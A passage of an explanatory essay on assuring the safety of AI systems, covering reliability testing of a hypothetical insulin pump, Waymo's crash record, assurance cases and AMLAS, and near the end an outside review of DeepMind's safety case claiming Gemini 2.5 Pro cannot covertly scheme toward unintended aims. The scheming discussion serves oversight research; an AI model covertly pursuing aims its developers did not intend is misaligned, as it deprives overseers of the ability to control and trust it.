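After 83,000 days without a failure, the probability that the pump meets its target is at least 95 per cent. The manufacturer has saved more than 200,000 days of testing. If its initial confidence had been only 50 per cent, the same calculation would have required about 327,000 failure-free days.

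The saving therefore comes from the initial belief, which someone has to justify. A good record with earlier products helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should put the chance that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten successes. But a success here means a product that achieved the very low failure rate, which few companies can show even once, and nobody has a good measure of how similar a new program is to an old one. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

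#### Targeted tests

Engineers can also look for failures where they expect them. In an earlier example, the average user cycles soon after a meal once in 1,000 days, and the target is met if fewer than 1 in 100 of those rides ends in a dangerous low. The manufacturer could arrange 300 such rides under medical supervision instead of waiting 300,000 days for about that many to happen. If none leads to a dangerous low, the rule of three supports the same limit of 1 in 100 per ride.

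This greatly reduces the amount of testing needed, but it depends on knowing how often people cycle after meals, and the result covers only that danger. Other dangers count towards the same target, and nobody can design a test for a situation that no one has thought of.

#### Testing the parts separately

*Design for Validation*, a paper from the early years of computer-controlled airliners, recommends that a system's reliability should not depend directly on numbers that engineers can't accurately determine. The pump's manufacturer could test the controller and monitor separately. It could support the controller's figure of one dangerous dose in 1,000 days by running it for 3,000 patient-days without a dangerous dose, and the monitor's figure of 1 miss in 100 by testing it on 300 dangerous doses on a bench.

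However, multiplying the two figures is valid only if the controller and monitor fail independently, which they would not if they shared a sensor. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in 1993 that modelling a program's internal structure does not avoid the problem, because showing that the parts fail independently also requires more testing than anyone can carry out.

#### Simulation

A computer can simulate a million patient-days in an afternoon. But the failure rate it finds is meaningful only if the simulated patients respond to insulin as real ones do, especially in the rare situations that cause harm. If the simulator uses the same fixed effect per unit of insulin as the controller, no simulated cyclist will have low blood sugar, however long the simulation runs.

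The manufacturer can compare the simulator with its trial records, but those will contain few or no dangerous lows. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures than for estimating how rare they are. An engineer can check whether a simulated failure could happen to a real patient.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. According to the company, its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Using real crashes makes the test more convincing than one with invented traffic. But people caused all of these crashes, so they don't include situations that only an automated car would get into.

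#### Releasing in stages

If 100 people use the pump for 100 days without a dangerous low, the manufacturer can claim a rate below 3 per 10,000 days of use. At the worst rate consistent with that result, there would be about 30 lows among 1,000 users over the next 100 days, or 300 among 10,000 users. Expanding to 1,000 users first limits the possible harm, provided the manufacturer has decided beforehand how many lows would make it stop. The early users still bear more risk than the later ones, and they should know that.

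### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has released its cars city by city and publishes more about the results than its competitors do. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026.

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo raises the figure for injury crashes because about 32 per cent of them go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly three-quarters instead of 82 per cent. The counts in the table follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

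| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Injury and airbag crashes are common enough to judge with confidence. Serious crashes are rarer, but the difference between 3 and 58 is too large to be due to chance. A count of 3 is compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58.

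The figures for single cities need more careful reading. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15 per cent chance of having no serious crashes.

It is also too early to judge Waymo's rate of fatal crashes. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report deaths separately. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so this one counts, and one fatal crash raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated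 in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that its cars were no worse than an average driver. Waymo gave 50,000 rides a week at the time and now gives about ten times as many, so the answer should come much sooner.

#### An independent check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the company's claim on behalf of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents on private property, and cases in which a person was driving. They then read the remaining 736 reports and judged whether a reasonable driver would have called the police. Only 22 per cent met this standard, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

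Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure for a longer period. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the crash rate was 76 per cent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

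Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco. That figure counts injuries, while the 35 per cent from Teoh and colleagues includes crashes in which no one was hurt. Teoh and colleagues also used the human crash rate for the whole urban area, which probably makes Waymo look worse than it is, because its cars spend more time in dense districts where crashes are common. An honest summary would give both figures and explain why they differ.

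#### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's figures by type of crash suggest that automatic emergency braking is not the main reason its cars crash less than average human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the comparison may mainly show that such braking works, because average human drivers include distracted people in old cars. But emergency braking mostly prevents rear-end collisions, where Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 48 per cent, compared with 96 per cent at intersections. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, also found 90 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for recent human-driven cars.

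Waymo's lower crash rate may be partly due to slower streets. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with low speed limits, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo adjusts for location but not for some other factors that affect risk, such as the time of day.

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) argues that a low crash rate per mile does not make a city safer if robotaxis add traffic. San Francisco recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, but Waymo's share of the traffic is too small for these totals to show much either way. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent before crashes went up. That would be wrong if its passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, because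 every such ride adds some risk. Waymo's injury crash rate is 18 per cent of the human rate, so it reduces injury crashes only if more than 18 per cent of its miles, including empty ones, replace human driving. The share is probably higher than that, but neither side has published it.

These objections qualify the result but don't overturn it. Waymo has good evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where it operates. The evidence doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison, or other companies' cars.

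### Watching the system in use

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone, such as passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman describes Waymo cars that failed to stop for school buses in Atlanta from September 2025. The violations continued after Waymo announced a fix in November and issued a recall in December. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that investigators should examine such cases before someone dies.

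Koopman was a main author of UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. It requires companies to define safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case, and crossing the threshold shows that the claim may be false. Some indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as hard braking, near misses or passing a school bus.

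The pump example shows why leading indicators are useful. At the target rate, 10,000 users have about three dangerous lows a month. If the rate doubles, they have about six, but six or more would also occur by chance in 8 per cent of months at the target rate. The manufacturer could therefore take months to be sure that the rate had risen. If it also counts the dangerous doses that the monitor blocks, about ten a day across all users, a doubling to twenty a day would be obvious within a week.

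The number of blocked doses has to track the danger it is meant to indicate. A faulty sensor that gives wrong readings to both the controller and the monitor causes lows without any blocked doses, and a broken monitor would make the count fall. The manufacturer should therefore investigate a sudden fall in the count as well as a rise.

The manufacturer also needs to check for distribution shift across all users, not just flag single unfamiliar inputs. It could compare each month's mix of ages, meals, glucose readings and exercise with the mix in the trial. If users cycle after meals once in 200 days instead of once in 1,000, these rides will cause five times as many lows, even though each ride is familiar to the controller. The manufacturer can calculate this increase before the extra lows happen, as long as the pump records exercise.

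Incident reports provide the final check, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much the system was used. American companies must report crashes of automated cars to the federal road safety regulator, but not the miles those cars drive, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. They read every report, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The regulator also changed its reporting thresholds in June 2025, which makes it harder to compare crashes before and after that date.

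The pump's manufacturer couldn't rely on complaints to learn of failures, because a user who feels shaky at night, drinks some juice and goes back to sleep may never report the episode. The sensor's log would show the low blood sugar, so the manufacturer should collect logs, with users' permission.

### When the model changes

All this evidence applies only to the version that people used. If the rule of three is applied strictly, the count starts again from zero after an update. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a programmer who fixes one fault may introduce another that is worse, with no upper limit to how much worse. Only a long period without failures can show that the repair did no damage.

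Waymo's published rates combine all its software versions, so they describe the company's history more than the software now on the road. Waymo explains that dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for a reliable comparison. For example, a new version that had driven 5 million miles would have had about three injury crashes at the usual rate and about seven at twice that rate. But even at the usual rate, seven or more would happen by chance about one time in 20. Waymo therefore approves each version through separate tests before release, and uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

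A manufacturer can keep some of its old evidence after an update by finding out what the update changes. It could replay the records of the pump's 300,000-day trial through both versions of the controller. If the two versions propose different doses only once per 100 patient-days, there are 3,000 changed doses to examine, and the old results still apply to the rest. To show that the changed doses add less than one dangerous low per 100,000 days, the manufacturer would have to find that none of the 3,000 causes one. But the trial records can't show how a patient's glucose would have responded to a dose she never received, so the manufacturer has to estimate that with a model of her body or test it in a new trial.

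#### Agreeing on changes in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers of medical devices to plan some updates before the first sale. Congress established these predetermined change control plans in law in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
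- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, a manufacturer that follows the protocol can make the changes without a new application. For the pump, a plan might permit retraining the controller on new patients' records every six months. It could require smaller dosing errors on a fixed set of test cases, no deterioration for any group of users, and a month-long trial with 500 volunteers before general release. It would not permit the manufacturer to extend the pump's use to children or remove the dose cap.

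This is a sensible compromise because the manufacturer has to choose its tests before it has an update it wants to sell. But it doesn't restore the lost evidence. No manufacturer could run a 300,000-day trial every six months, so the protocol has to use common errors as a guide to rare ones. A retrained controller could make smaller errors on average and still be more dangerous after a bicycle ride, which is a good reason to include the supervised rides among the fixed tests.

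#### Models that someone else can change

A change control plan assumes that the manufacturer knows when its system changes. That may not be true if the pump sends meal descriptions to a language model on another company's servers. The provider could replace the model, alter its hidden instructions or add a filter, and the pump would receive different carbohydrate estimates without the manufacturer having changed anything. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Those models are out of date, but the result shows that a newer version can be much worse at a particular task.

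The manufacturer could send the model the same 300 meal descriptions every morning and stop using it if any estimate is more than 30 grams too high. If none is, the result would support an error rate below 1 per cent on meals of that kind. This test could catch a large change but might miss a rare new error, and the provider might change the model an hour later. A contract that fixes the version and requires notice of any change would be better, though providers eventually retire old versions. A manufacturer that needs to accumulate evidence over years would do best to run a model on its own servers, where it can decide when to change the model and start collecting evidence again.

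## Writing the assurance case and having it reviewed

By this stage the pump's manufacturer has a table of hazards, a contract for each part, a record of planted doses and the results of a long trial. From these documents alone, an assessor couldn't tell which test supports which promise, or whether any promise lacks a test. An assurance case makes those connections explicit. Since 2010, American regulators have asked for one from makers of infusion pumps, including insulin pumps.

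### The parts of a case

| Part | What it is | Example from the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | The monitor stops at least 99 in 100 dangerous doses |
| Evidence | Facts that bear on the claim | 300 bench tests without a miss |
| Argument | The reason the evidence supports the claim | The test doses resemble the ones the controller gets wrong |
| Context | The conditions under which the claim holds | Adults doing no more than light exercise |
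| Defeater | A specific doubt that would break the argument | Every bench test gave the monitor a correct glucose reading |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. "The pump is safe" does not yet qualify, because nobody could check it without knowing who is using the pump, what harm counts and how often it may happen.

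Engineers usually draw a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Two notations from the 1990s are common. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the names in the table. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is a "goal", an argument is a "strategy" and an item of evidence is a "solution". GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications, so a reader can quickly see what the engineers took for granted.

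Justifying a link between claims is harder than drawing it. Suppose the manufacturer lists seven hazards and shows that it has controlled each one. If there is an eighth, the pump may still be unsafe. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) therefore want engineers to add a "side claim" that the list is complete, with its own evidence. They would like every step to be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. Where that is impossible, they want engineers to mark the gap in the argument.

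### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for one learned component. Researchers there first published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using the example of a network that finds stop signs in a driverless car's camera images.

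1. Scope: engineers work out what the component must do for the vehicle to be safe, without mentioning machine learning. The network must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of it, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of images.
2. Requirements: they translate this into scores that machine-learning developers can measure. The example uses mean average precision, which combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are real and how well it locates them. The score must be at least 0.90, and must stay there in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.
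3. Data: they specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the pictures come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. It also adds artificial pictures of heavy rain, because the real ones are too few.
4. Learning: developers train many candidate networks, record the reason for each decision, and choose the one with the best balance between missed and imaginary signs.
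5. Verification: other people test the chosen network on data that its developers have never used. They deliberately include difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk.
6. Deployment: engineers install the network on the car's own computer, which may store its numbers less precisely, and repeat the tests there. They also plan how to monitor the network and what the car should do if one of their assumptions fails.

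The team does this work alongside development, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Each stage has a GSN template with blanks for the system's details. The completed templates together form the safety case.

The second stage deserves the most suspicion, because a requirement can lose its meaning when it is translated. If testers average over all the images, a network could reach 95 per cent by detecting 19 out of 20 signs in all their images and the twentieth in none. A car with that network would drive through one stop sign in 20. A car whose network missed a random 5 per cent of the images of each sign would hardly ever fail to stop. The two networks could have similar average scores, so the team would also have to set a limit for each sign. Paterson and colleagues require a justification for the chosen score, but they list the definition of precise metrics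 among the questions that AMLAS leaves open.

Completeness of the data is also harder to achieve than it sounds. The team is supposed to have pictures of every combination of conditions that can occur. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations.

The published use closest to the insulin pump is the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. According to Paterson and colleagues, the first two stages were a significant challenge, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work together to define an unsafe treatment. In another project, clinical use of a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design, so the team had to return to its hazard analysis. For example, the tool could correctly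 detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

AMLAS assumes that the engineers of the whole system chose the right safety requirements, so even a perfect AMLAS case for the pump's controller would not show that the pump is safe. It also mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before use. If the pump's controller learned by reinforcement, as the AI Clinician did, the manufacturer could start from *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts the six AMLAS stages to that kind of training. Its running example is a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in unsafe zones.

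### SMIRK: a complete published case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders have few full examples to study. To provide one, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an emergency braking system called SMIRK and published its safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They released the software, the data and all 34 documents that AMLAS requires. SMIRK works only in a driving simulator, and they stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

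Its operational design domain is limited to a car driving at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a straightforward country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the main part of what the team calls a safety cage, rejects images unlike those in the training data. If the object passes both checks and a few simple rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, the car brakes.

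The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it might brake hard for nothing, in which case the driver can't prevent it. This helps to explain why the requirements are stricter about false detections than about misses:

- it must miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres
- it must produce no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres
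- in 99 per cent of sequences of five images, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one of the five.

The last requirement is much harder than the first. If a network missed 7 per cent of images independently, only about 96 per cent of sequences would stay within the limit of one miss. To reach 99 per cent, the network could miss only about 3.3 per cent of images. In practice, whatever hides a pedestrian in one image usually hides her in the next, so misses tend to come in runs and the target is even harder to meet.

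#### What the tests found

Borg and colleagues divided eight simulated people among separate data sets. They trained the network on three adults and reserved a woman in business clothes, a child and a road worker for the final verification, which engineers from a different company carried out. On their 27,843 tuning images, the developers found a detection threshold that kept false detections within the limit of one per 1,000.

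The safety cage did less well. Its results for close objects were "highly unreliable", so the team switched it off for anything nearer than 10 metres. At 70 kilometres per hour a car covers 10 metres in about half a second, and by then it should already be braking. But the cage does not check an object that first appears within that distance.

They also decided that an object stays rejected once the cage has rejected it. This reduces unnecessary braking but makes the system more likely to ignore real pedestrians. A four-second encounter at ten images a second produces 40 images. If the cage wrongly rejected a pedestrian in one image per 1,000, it would ignore about 4 per cent of pedestrians for the rest of the encounter.

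The scores are easy to misread. The testers compare the box the network draws around a person with the correct box, dividing the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. A score below 0.5 counts as a false detection. In one image, the network drew a box around a real pedestrian but left out part of her. The detection scored 0.3 and failed, although braking for her would have been right. The team therefore also tested the whole car in the simulator.

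#### What the case does not support

Borg and colleagues claim to have enough evidence for SMIRK's learned component within its domain, but they acknowledge several limits. The simulator offered only five simple shapes, such as cones and spheres, as objects to ignore, so the case provides little evidence about animals or rubbish on a road. The system isn't meant to recognise people who are sitting or lying down. The team could examine fairness only by age and sex, and every child in the simulator's catalogue is a boy.

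The tests of the whole car also have a gap. The team chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations, and reports that these cover every pair of conditions. But six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them, so 25 scenarios can't cover them all unless some pairs are impossible. The published list has no child walking straight towards the car, for instance. The tests may still be adequate, and the team could easily add the missing pairs. Readers can find the gap only because the team published the list, which is a good argument for publishing safety cases.

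If a case for one pedestrian on an empty road takes 34 documents, a case for a city would be enormous.

### A short case for the pump

The top claim in the pump's assurance case might be that the pump causes at most one dangerous low per 100,000 patient-days when adults use it within its stated domain. The numbers are again invented. Each of the four principles of trust by design can support a smaller claim.

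| Principle | Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and explanations | The dose cap keeps glucose at 70 mg/dL or above | Tests and review of the cap's code | The cap assumes 50 mg/dL per unit, but after cycling a unit lowers glucose by 80 |
| Causality and grounding | One unit lowers a resting user's glucose by no more than 50 | A trial with randomly assigned dose settings | The trial measured an average, and some users respond more strongly |
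| Modularity and compositionality | The monitor stops 99 in 100 dangerous doses | 300 bench tests without a miss, which the 3/*n* rule turns into a miss rate below 1 in 100 | The controller and the monitor share a sensor |
| Human agency and oversight | The user refuses 8 in 10 of the bad doses she sees | Planted doses | When the sensor is wrong, the display shows her the wrong reading too |

The manufacturer can answer the first two defeaters by calculating the cap from the strongest response to insulin it finds, including after exercise, but it would then have to accept higher glucose in most users.

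The shared sensor does more damage because it weakens two branches. If a tenth of the dangerous doses come from a wrong reading, this common-cause failure raises the rate from 1 to 10.9 dangerous lows per 100,000 days. The user would have to stop 91 per cent of those doses to bring the rate back to the target. In the tests with planted wrong doses she caught 80 per cent, but the display showed her glucose correctly. That result is therefore almost no evidence that she would catch doses based on a wrong reading, which are the ones the manufacturer now needs her to stop.

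So the design has to change. Suppose a second sensor of a different type reduces the shared failures from 10 per cent of dangerous doses to 1 per cent. The rate falls to 2.0, still twice the target. If the engineers also halve how often the controller proposes a dangerous dose, from once in 1,000 days to once in 2,000, the rate falls to 1.0 and the claim holds without relying on the user. But this leaves no margin, and the manufacturer needs new evidence for both improvements.

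The four claims would not guarantee the top claim even if every defeater were answered. For example, the pump's motor could keep running after it should have stopped, which none of the four principles addresses. The case also needs a branch for the hardware and a side claim that the hazard analysis, done with STPA for example, has found every way the system could cause a low. Trust by design gives a manufacturer material for the case but no way to determine when the case is complete.

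### How cases go wrong

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in his 2009 report that escaped fuel had probably met a very hot pipe, and that this danger had been part of the design for decades.

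The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed for the Ministry of Defence less than two years earlier. Haddon-Cave called it the best chance to find the fault. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway", and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, and neither the ministry's team nor its independent adviser stopped the case from going through. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents that the operators could understand and use, and wanted to call them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for risk.

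Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, thinks even honest, competent engineers are prone to confirmation bias when they write a safety case. In a 2011 paper she objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She recommended that they try to show the system is unsafe instead. She also complained that the literature on safety cases was mostly opinion and advice, with little testing of whether safety cases make systems safer.

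Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. To counter it, they require engineers to search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the case) as systematically as they search for hazards, and to record what they find. Engineers can also write a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. They may accept the case only when they have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts can remain if someone has examined and consciously accepted them.

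Defeaters come in two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of a dangerous dose that the monitor let through. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, if the 300 bench tests used last year's version of the monitor, they don't show that the current version is as good, though it may be.

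To judge how much a piece of evidence is worth, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely it would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One measure of the difference is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

where *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

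If the manufacturer reports 10,000 patient-days without a dangerous low, a pump ten times better than the target would achieve this 99 per cent of the time, and a pump twice as bad as the target 82 per cent of the time. The measure is (0.99 − 0.82) / (0.99 + 0.82), or about 0.09, which is low because the worse pump would probably pass the trial too. The better pump would complete 300,000 patient-days without a low 74 per cent of the time and the worse pump 0.25 per cent of the time, so the measure for the longer trial is 0.99. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend rough judgments such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers in most cases, since engineers can seldom estimate the probabilities this well.

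Their reply to Leveson is good, but it depends on who searches for defeaters. A team that wants its product approved can list ten minor defeaters, answer them all and feel thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby describe competent outside reviewers as a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that they usually take part only occasionally, and mostly near the end.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

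An outside team used Assurance 2.0 to review Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier AI model. In the case, DeepMind argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report their findings and methods in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

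The reviewers began by reading the case separately and writing down their concerns, so that nobody's first impression would steer the others. They then examined what the case covered, drew their own model of the system and worked out how harm might arise. Two of them each checked the logic of one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote three countercases. Throughout, they followed Leveson's advice and tried to show the system was not safe to deploy.

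Many of the problems concerned the scope of the case:

- DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in it. The reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
- DeepMind supplied no model of the system. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.
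- The case was for "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- DeepMind published no hazard analysis, and no safety requirements derived from one. The reviewers note that these documents may exist.

The case also lacked evidence for a central premise, that people under DeepMind's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind listed its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph appealing to past experience with employees, which they called an intuitive analogy.

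The reviewers offered two counterexamples, both accidents. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The second example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, since the loss was less than half their own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could reply that its case was about deliberate harm, but the premise as written has no such limit, so the CrowdStrike example is enough to show that it needs rewording.

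The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model performed on the particular tasks, but only weak support to broader claims about what it could do in real use. DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters and still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. Assurance 2.0 requires that explanation as well as a record of the doubts.

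The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used this case to make a decision or had meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is right for learning how to review such cases but harsh for a research paper. They also praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field.

The review is also weak evidence for Assurance 2.0 itself. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the method, and no second team reviewed the same case without it. Many of the problems, such as the missing definition of harm, would probably be obvious to any experienced safety engineer. The two reviewers who formally weighed the evidence valued the discipline of doing so but found the results "not directly useful".

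### What developers still judge for themselves

A safety case for a frontier model is harder to write than one for a pump, and better drafting won't remove the difficulties. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what such a model can do after training it, and that a company building on another company's model may not control its updates. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so the argument becomes that the new system is no worse than the old one, which is convincing only if somebody knows how good the old one was.

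Developers nevertheless increasingly say they want safety cases. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework commits the company to reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels, and before some large internal deployments. Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve a similar purpose, and METR has reviewed some of them. In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to be required to produce safety cases before training runs continue. The decision would then come much earlier than release, when the developer has less evidence about what the finished model will do.

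The developer still makes most of the judgments. It words the claim, decides what counts as severe harm, runs most of the tests, and decides which remaining doubts are acceptable and what outsiders may see. The pump's manufacturer would make many of the same judgments in its first draft, but a regulator could refuse to let it sell the pump. DeepMind's reviewers had no such power, and their report appeared ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

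In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outside assessors work with a developer throughout a project. The assessors would interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and examine both the finished product and how the team made its decisions. Kim and colleagues tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. The researchers consider the results encouraging but early, and did not test whether a better process leads to a safer system.

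Involving reviewers earlier would make it easier to finish the review before release. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for a single round of comments, and a developer under commercial pressure is unlikely to hold back a finished model for several rounds. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers give trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence, and tell everyone else that the evidence exists and how the argument uses it. A developer could do this voluntarily for its next model. It could also state before the review starts which findings would make it delay the release.
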